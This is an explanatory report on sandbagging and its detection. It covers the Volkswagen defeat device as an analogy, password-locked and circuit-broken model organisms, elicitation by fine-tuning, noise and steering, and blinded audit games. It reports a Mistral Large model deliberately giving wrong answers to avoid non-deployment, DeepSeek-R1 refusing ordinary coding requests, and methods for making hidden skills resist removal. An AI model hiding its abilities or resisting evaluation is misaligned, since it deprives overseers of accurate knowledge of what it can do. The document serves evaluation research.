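The first evidence came from researchers who had no access to the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal NOx limit of about 0.04 grams per kilometre on the road, and a second Volkswagen emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In the laboratory, on the FTP-75 test, they emitted only 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre. The third car, which was not a Volkswagen, met the limit on the road except on hilly routes.

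Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. They had also measured them on the road with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. But their conclusions did not include a cause for the gap, which was not in itself proof of cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not be surprising. For the two Volkswagens, the ratio was at least 12. However, the second car had met the limit on flat motorway at a steady 120 km/h, so an engineering fault that appeared only in some conditions was still a possible explanation.

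The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than a year investigating the discrepancy, running more tests and asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company also presented a software update as an improvement, but the update made the test detection more accurate. The updated software checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which does not happen on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions of the software, apparently released in December 2014, during the investigation.

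The regulators learned the real cause after they threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing to hide the software. The next day an employee disobeyed the script and told the California regulator that the cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted on 3 September that it had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. The notice covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

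The larger engines show that a company's assurance can be unreliable. In January 2015, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) refused to approve Audi's new models until the company confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that false assurance in March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. After Volkswagen's admission about the smaller engines, the regulator announced in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines* that it would go beyond its usual procedures. In a letter dated 2 November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) told Volkswagen that it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with a new method as well as the standard test cycles. The same day, the EPA accused the company of using a defeat device in the larger engines. Volkswagen denied it, but Audi admitted it on 19 November.

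### What established intent

The road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently during a test, and internal records showed that people had planned this. According to the statement of facts in the plea agreement, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limits and attract enough customers. That May, an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function borrowed from Audi was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form. In November, after a briefing on the defeat device, a supervisor decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

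After hardware failures in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was straining their exhaust systems. They used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document.

In August 2015, shortly before Volkswagen's formal admission, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi then deleted thousands of documents, and some asked their counterparts at an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* lists obstruction of justice among the three crimes, along with conspiracy and importing goods by means of false statements.

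Prosecutors also indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In a separate *Plea Agreement* with the department, the German engineering contractor IAV admitted conspiracy and agreed to a $35 million fine.

The code was also strong evidence of intent, although Contag and colleagues published their analysis after the confession. They searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. In at least 268 of these, the test check could affect how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, and in 247 they confirmed that it changed the settings. Some of the stored limits closely followed official test profiles, which is hard to explain innocently. But the code did not show who had approved its use. Bosch appears to have written it, while Volkswagen chose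 the values that made it work.

Contag and colleagues also analysed the Fiat 500X, whose maker, Fiat Chrysler, had denied using any mechanism to detect a laboratory test. In that car, 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, a timer made the system clean its NOx trap less often. The technical documents separated the logic for official approval tests from the logic for "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the analysis was published. The researchers could determine from the code what the car did, but without internal records or an admission they could not establish what particular people at the company knew.

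Investigators of an AI model would face two further problems. The model's weights do not contain a readable list of limits that they could compare with a published test. Also, even a discrepancy as large as Volkswagen's would not show whether the developer or the model was the source, because a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas a car has no goals of its own and a person must have written any software in it that recognises a test.

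### A different model on a leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The score came from an unreleased version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and was high enough for second place. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version". Users noticed that this version's answers were longer and used far more emojis than those of the model they could download.

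LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer how the model it submitted differed from the one it released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The released model ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The Llama 4 substitution raised the model's score, and the leaderboard measured what people liked, so this was not sandbagging. But a developer could use the same method to lower a score. The discrepancy was easy to find because the public could see answers from both versions. In a confidential evaluation, outsiders would not see the submitted model's answers. The evaluator could compare them with the released model's answers, perhaps with a statistical test, but would have to test again after release.

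### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A developer can also release a model that performs worse on certain subjects for reasons outsiders cannot establish. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive.

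CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, tested models on 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. Some versions added a detail irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It ran each combination of task and prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 responses that a person had also graded, this grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

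When prompts included none of these details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. For the Tibetan control system, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, about 43% higher. CrowdStrike made many comparisons, and this one used only 250 responses, so chance may account for part of the increase. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for several other triggers, including mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

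DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its chain of thought contained a detailed plan for the code, followed by a brief refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals had to come from the weights rather than from a filter.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained it to. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad qualities. The insecure code would then be a side effect, similar to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated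 ways.

The modest increase seems to fit a side effect, but a careful saboteur might also prefer a small effect that is hard to notice. CrowdStrike had the model's weights but not its training data, which would be more informative. Examples that paired these groups with deliberately flawed code would point to intent, while a dataset with only political material would make a side effect more likely.

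It found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. If the smaller model picked up the pattern from those answers, a company could unknowingly copy such a weakness from someone else's model.

The DeepSeek finding does not show sandbagging under the definition used here, because the poor code appeared in ordinary programming work and there is no evidence that DeepSeek or the model expected to benefit from a lower score. CrowdStrike could find the pattern because politically sensitive subjects were obvious subjects to test, but testers would have no similar clue to an arbitrary password.

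### Whether developer-induced sandbagging has happened

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a developer deliberately lowering a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 are not such a case, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic weakened Mythos 5.2 on purpose.

How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have found out. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that at least one case has occurred. Let $q$ be the probability that it would be public by now if it had. Given that nobody has reported one, the probability that a case has occurred is

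$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 20%. The lack of reports reduces the probability to about 2% if $q$ is 90%, but only to about 18% if $q$ is 10%.

For AI evaluations, $q$ is probably low. Volkswagen's cars were on public roads, and researchers could measure their exhaust without the company's permission. Yet the West Virginia study came about six years after the first sales in 2008, and Volkswagen took more than another year to admit the cheating. Engineers had objected inside the company as early as 2006, but no employee told regulators the truth until 2015.

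An AI developer would be harder to catch. Few outside organisations can test a frontier model before its release, and many of these have only black-box access. After release, safeguards may block dangerous questions, so an independent researcher who gets a weak result cannot easily compare it with the developer's score. Developers also replace their models within months, which leaves little time to investigate a discrepancy.

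There are also reasons to think $p$ is low, at least for some skills. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5's hacking ability because security companies will pay for it, so a low score would have cost it sales. The incentive to score well is weaker for biological weapons, because customers may want a model that is good at biology, but few legitimate customers need the dangerous capabilities.

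## Experiments with underperformance trained in by researchers

Researchers have no confirmed case to examine, so they have built their own. They measure a model's ability, make the model underperform, and test whether an elicitation method can restore the ability. A model deliberately given a bad trait is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Model organisms are useful because the experimenters know the true score, which evaluators don't know when they test a model suspected of sandbagging.

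These experiments closely resemble developer-induced sandbagging, because people choose the strategy and carry it out with tools any developer has. They resemble model-initiated sandbagging less closely, since the model usually has nothing to gain by failing.

### Instructions and passwords

Van der Weij and colleagues used the two most common designs in 2024. They instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail on dangerous subjects, and both models did so while maintaining their general performance. They also password-locked smaller models, which then hid their knowledge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, even though the training had used other questions. The researchers also got models to aim at a chosen score and to imitate a weaker model. Both techniques would be useful to a dishonest developer, because a score just under a threshold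 attracts less suspicion than a very low one, and a weaker model's mistakes look like a real lack of knowledge.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) quotes a system prompt telling the model that it must answer wrongly if a correct answer might give away dangerous information. A model that scores low under this prompt is following instructions. The instructed design therefore simulates a developer's hidden instruction fairly well, but it is poor evidence of what a model would do without one.

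Password-locking changes the weights instead. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, set out the standard recipe. For a problem $x$, let $s(x)$ be a strong model's answer, $w(x)$ a much weaker model's answer, and $p$ the password. The training set is

$$D = \{(x,\; w(x))\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; s(x))\}.$$

A model fine-tuned on $D$ gives strong answers when the password surrounds the problem and imitates the weak model otherwise. For programming, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a version of DeepSeek with 7 billion parameters, which imitated Pythia-1B, a model with about 1 billion. They also locked models on maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU.

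### How little training undoes a lock

The researchers then tried to recover the skills without the password. On the three tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers worked little better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred answers, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model less to learn from than a complete solution.

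The good answers came from GPT-4 or from reference solutions. An evaluator of a frontier model may have no stronger model to supply such answers and few experts who can write them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own true level, however many examples they saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. A low score after that kind of training is weaker evidence that the skill is missing than a low score after training on good answers.

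An evaluator may also prefer not to write out correct answers about weapons, and training on another subject can sometimes work instead. Fine-tuning on one branch of maths unlocked the others, and a model locked on both maths and programming usually recovered both after training on one. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the transfer varied between subjects. Training on good answers from a subject that the lock had never covered was not very effective, so the evaluator still has to guess at least one subject that the developer locked.

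Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can supply good answers but somebody can recognise them. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. That recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct attempts to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model had learned to produce random text.

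Fine-tuning on imperfect answers can get a model to make a real attempt, and reinforcement learning can then take it beyond the quality of those answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the combination often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues also fine-tuned on weak demonstrations before using reinforcement learning, according to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026). The order matters to evaluators because their own answers will increasingly be weaker than what the model can produce.

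### Locks that are harder to undo

A plain password lock is easy to build, and a developer with more at stake might build a stronger one. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), added a tougher design called circuit breaking, a second round of training that pushes the model's activations away from their normal values whenever the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills, steering the activations failed, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

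Later experiments report how much of the lost accuracy a method restores. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{locked}}},$$

so 0% means that the method changed nothing and 100% that it closed the gap. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on every one. On a circuit-broken model that they built themselves, it recovered at most 19%. The skill was still there, since the model answered almost as well as the original when it had the password.

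In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had designed. The table shows accuracy in percent after each method. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of the same Mistral model, the second trained to follow instructions. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which groups attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) whose activity normally varies together. It then adjusts only the heads that lose the most connections within their group when the model underperforms.

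| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
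| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did badly here on the plain locks, which prompting opened easily, but did much better on one of the circuit-broken models. Greenblatt and colleagues' earlier findings suggest two possible reasons for the poor results on plain locks. Opening a multiple-choice lock takes a few hundred examples, and some of Niyigaba and colleagues' comparisons used only four or sixteen. Examples from outside the locked subject also help little, and Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from MMLU, whereas the locks hid answers to WMDP. Neither reason explains why fine-tuning worked so much better on one circuit-broken model. How well a lock holds seems to depend a good deal on who built it and how, so the recovery rate for one set of models is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

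The measured recovery also depends on how researchers score it. Le and colleagues tested their method on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

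Their method, reference-grafting, needs no fine-tuning. They record the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. Then, while the model runs, they set its activations along that direction to their honest value. On the eleven plain locks this recovered 94% to 101%, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough. Recordings made on school science also restored performance on hazardous biology. But the method requires recordings of honest answers, and an evaluator who could get those at will would hardly need it. When the password wasn't used at all, recovery on hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%.

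Adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal sandbagging without requiring good answers or honest behaviour. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that small random changes should make an honest model perform worse, but might disrupt the cause of a sandbagging model's failure before they damage the underlying skill. They divided the best score among the noisy copies by the original score. This ratio never exceeded about 1.14 for honest models, but ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to fail and was 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models. The evaluator needs permission to alter the weights but does not have to see them, which a secretive developer might find easier to accept.

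Other teams had much less success with noise. It recovered no more than 3% of the gap on any of Le and colleagues' eleven locks, and the table shows it failing on all four Mistral models. The results may differ partly because of how recovery was measured. A model whose score rises from 4% to 20% has a ratio of 5 but still gets most questions wrong. Tice and colleagues also took the best of about 500 noisy copies, which favours copies that scored well by chance. A jump in score under noise is good evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of a jump does little to show that a low score is genuine.

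Prompting, the only one of these methods that a black-box evaluator can use, also gives mixed results. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed two models to fail on MMLU and then put five correctly answered examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 27% to 73%, while Mistral-24B's fell from 24% to 16%.

Researchers' password locks can also be less exact than ordinary password checks, which accept only one string. Tan and colleagues trained locks into three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then inserted the internal traces that different passwords leave, which has the same effect as typing the passwords before the question. A wrong password in the same format unlocked the models about as well as the right one, and part of a password recovered part of the skill. The models seem to have learned something closer to detecting that a code is present, so a guess is far more likely to work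 than it would be against the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

### Whether training restored the skill or taught it

Researchers can use the password to check whether a model organism had a skill before fine-tuning. Evaluators of a real model have no password, but the amount of training needed to bring out the skill should give them a clue. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a skill that is already present may need very little data and computing power to bring out. For example, a model that programs well after training on one good answer must already have known how, because one answer is not enough to teach programming.

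Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this idea to test for hidden habits rather than hidden skills. They trained five models to misbehave in some way, such as leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. They could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls using ten prompting attacks. They then fine-tuned both groups on examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, while letting only a small fraction of the parameters change. When 5% of the parameters could change, the models with the hidden habit picked it up faster than the controls. No model learned anything when too few parameters could change, and the controls caught up when too many could.

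The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had trained in for the experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the parameters of a small add-on produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training the whole add-on, and none of two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. If the method carried over to skills, an evaluator could compare how readily a suspect model and a similar model learn virology. Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit, and the comparison needs a control that the evaluator can trust.

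The way researchers build a model organism can blur the same distinction. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that two models can display a planted behaviour equally often even though one has lost much of its general fluency. One organism, trained to answer only yes or no about buying a car, could no longer give any reason for its decision. A method may fail on such a model because the training destroyed what the method was meant to detect.

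In most of these experiments, the testers also knew there was something to find. The UK AI Security Institute removed this advantage in a blinded audit game.

### How far this reaches a model with its own aims

There is fairly good evidence that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model's weights on a few good answers will often recover a skill hidden by an ordinary developer-made lock. The models in these experiments did have the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that they did not model a developer who tries hard to defeat the evaluator, for instance by building a model that loses the skill when fine-tuned.

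It is harder to generalize from these experiments to model-initiated sandbagging. A password lock is a simple rule that researchers add to a finished model, and fine-tuning tends to change a model only superficially. Tice and colleagues argue that sandbagging learned during a model's main training might be embedded more deeply. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a version of this idea on models with only 18 million parameters, which applied simple functions to strings of digits. Unlocking the models that learned the lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking those that had it added later. The difference is modest, but models this small, with no goals, may not be representative of models that choose to sandbag.

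The locked models kept making weak but sincere attempts that reinforcement learning could reward. A model engaged in exploration hacking would avoid such attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to resist reinforcement learning.

The way underperformance is induced also seems to affect how it appears in a model's activations. Le and colleagues found that instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction in the activations. The direction from an instructed model recovered almost none of the lost performance in a fine-tuned one. They did not test sandbagging that no one had deliberately induced, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to share a direction with any of the three.

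In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) object more generally that if a few rounds of prompting can get a model organism to reveal what it is hiding, a method's success against it may reflect the organism's weakness more than the method's strength, and is weak evidence that the method would work on more capable models. They argue that a useful organism should hold back only where its overseer would not notice, keep holding back under pressure, and still have the knowledge. Their own organism resisted prompting better than earlier ones, and in its private reasoning it still identified the code flaws that it left out of its answers. This makes it a harder test for elicitation methods, although people still chose what it should hide.

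One of Tice and colleagues' experiments comes closer to sandbagging that a model chooses itself. They told Mistral Large to do its best on maths problems, but let it read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 67% of 30 problems right, and in its reasoning it wrote about giving wrong answers to protect its deployment. Two copies of the model with added noise got all 30 right and did not mention the note. Nobody had instructed or trained the model to fail, but the researchers had given it a reason to and made sure it read the note.

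If fine-tuning recovers a skill, the earlier low score understated the model's ability, whether the developer or the model hid the skill. A score that stays low after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Evaluators can point to many models with simple password locks that the same training unlocked. They have no such record for models with aims of their own, because nobody has yet had a model whose true ability they knew and that hid it for reasons they had not supplied.

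## Blinded audit games and the effect of access

When testers already know that a model is sandbagging, their experiment shows how well a method recovers the hidden capability, but not how often the method would wrongly flag a model that isn't sandbagging.

An audit game can measure how well auditors detect a hidden behaviour and how much access helps them. A red team hides the behaviour in one or more models, and the auditors look for it with a fixed set of tools and number of hours. A referee who knows what the red team did enforces the rules and judges the answers. The organisers can give the auditors more access to the same models, or give different teams different access, and see whether the verdicts improve. This tests the value of access more directly than comparing separate experiments, which also differ in their models and testers.

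### Two sandbaggers among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, organised with researchers from FAR.AI, a nonprofit, and Anthropic. The red team submitted five models and chose the tests. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password, proving it had the skill. An innocent model could score no more than 5 points below the public model it came from. The red team could also teach any model odd habits that did not affect its score, to mislead the auditors.

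The auditors did not know how the red team had trained the models, and the rules barred them from working out which public models these came from. They could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be honest, but not with the other models under audit, because a real evaluator often has only one model to examine.

To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every innocent model at most 50%. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

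Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless they received their password. Cedar underperformed on many subjects. Oak underperformed only on a hacking test, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Oak's password was the indentation of the tool descriptions. It failed the test when they were indented by the usual four spaces and performed at full ability when they were indented by two. The three decoys came from other public models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was sandbagging, first without permission to train the models and then with it.

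| Model | What the red team had built | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking test, with a habit of using double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, with the same habit as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

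In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to analyse the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. They judged all three models that were not sandbagging to be sandbagging, and wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was not sandbagging. They put the probability that it was sandbagging on the hacking test at 75%, after a change of prompt raised its score by 8 points.

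Reading the answers had worked better in an easier trial game. One sandbagger in that game had learned from the answers of a model told to make mistakes, and some of its errors were clearly deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The auditors gave it 91%. Cedar had learned from a model that was actually weaker, so its mistakes looked genuine. A careless developer might therefore leave evidence in a model's outputs that a careful one would not.

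Asking the models did not help either, because the sandbagging models gave incriminating answers no more often than the others. Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, from which Cedar and Oak came, falsely confessed in response to three questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for six. Three models from other developers made no false confessions.

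The auditors found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a more capable model, but Yew was the same model as their trusted reference, made to look larger. The referee counted it as innocent because it was performing as well as it could. A developer who submitted such a model in place of its real product would still be sandbagging.

### What permission to train added

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They took Claude Opus's correct answer to one test question, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors correctly changed their verdict. They also narrowly cleared Maple.

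However, they got Oak wrong. They had trained it on reasoning and coding questions and saw no improvement in hacking, so they lowered their probability that it was sandbagging to 49%. They had no time to prepare a demonstration for the hacking test or to train Yew. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five, since the new access had corrected two wrong verdicts and reversed a correct one.

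After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a single correct solution from the hacking test, and its score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration from the right test was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. The auditors probably would have caught Oak if they had tried this, so they failed because they lacked time as well as because the method was limited.

Training the models not to refuse harmful requests recovered none of the hidden performance of either sandbagging model and lowered most scores. Adding noise to the weights had worked well for Tice and colleagues, but it worked poorly when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not, a difference too small to show whether a model is sandbagging in an individual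 case.

### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

A method can remove sandbagging reliably without being able to detect it. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's score by $u$ points. As a simplification, this gain has two parts,

$$u = h + g,$$

where $h$ is the performance the model was holding back and $g$ is the improvement that the same training would give an honest model. An evaluator who wants to remove sandbagging needs the training to release all of $h$, and it matters little if $g$ comes along too. An evaluator who wants to detect sandbagging has to know whether $h$ is greater than zero, but sees only $u$.

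In the game, $g$ was sometimes large. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning questions. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking test by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain cannot be counted as hidden performance that the password unlocks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always replied the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Keeping the best version from each training run also inflates the gain, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

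An evaluator deciding whether a model needs safeguards can therefore train the model first and use the higher score, without determining whether anyone was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers in the short term. But detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

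Oak shows that removing sandbagging may require the demonstration to come from the same test on which the model is holding back. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no agreed correct answer to demonstrate. Imitating another model's answers may also disrupt the reasoning style of a model trained to think at length. According to the AI Security Institute, outside testers often lack permission to train the models they examine.

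A determined developer could also make sandbagging harder to remove. Finke and colleagues trained their model organism to keep withholding code flaws after fine-tuning. Two training steps on a weaker model's answers made an ordinary password-locked model reveal most of what it was hiding, but had little effect on theirs. A little more training overcame this resistance, so an evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that the model was hiding nothing.

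### A developer's strategy, not the model's

The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so Taylor and colleagues describe their game as "representative of the case of a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators". The game is weaker evidence about a model that decides to sandbag by itself, which could be easier or harder to catch.

Such a model might be easier to catch because it would have to work out when to fail, on which tasks and how badly, and an evaluator could read this reasoning if it appeared in the chain of thought. Cedar didn't need to reason this way because it had been trained to imitate a weaker model in certain conditions. It also may not have represented itself as underperforming on purpose. A model that represented this more clearly might be more likely to confess or to trigger a probe. Prompts designed to get a confession worked better on the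 trial sandbagger with the obvious mistakes than on Cedar or Oak, which weakly supports this idea.

Model-initiated sandbagging might be harder to catch because the model could adapt. A password-locked model follows the same rule whatever the auditor does, while a model with an aim could recognise a training attempt. It might then answer correctly during training to avoid being changed, but keep failing tests it thought were not part of training. It could also resist reinforcement learning through exploration hacking. Some models might underperform without representing this as deliberate, which would leave no revealing thought to find.

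The failure of output analysis is worrying for evaluators whether sandbagging is developer-induced or model-initiated, since it shows that a capable model can imitate a weaker one closely enough to fool people who are looking for such imitation. But a model without special training might be less convincing.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An earlier game compared teams with different levels of access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the separate system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth team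 had only black-box access and did not find it.

This fits the idea that access matters, but one failure by one team could also reflect its skill or luck. The game also doesn't separate the value of weights from that of training data, since the successful teams had both. One tool that could recover the objective was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into patterns that people can often interpret. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions to the model failed every time under realistic conditions. In their own experiment, black-box auditors who did not know which politician a model secretly favoured failed to expose the loyalty. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples, so the data can be revealing even without the weights.

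Human teams are expensive and can't replay a game once they know the answer, whereas AI auditors can start afresh each time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one AI auditor solved the Marks game in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

### Automated auditors and their tools

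Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. It played 16 games against each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600.

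With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful addition, which raised the success rate to 58%, was a tool that had another AI model write many varied openings for the suspect to continue outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, the rate stayed at about 35%. In two thirds of those games, the auditor never used the tool.

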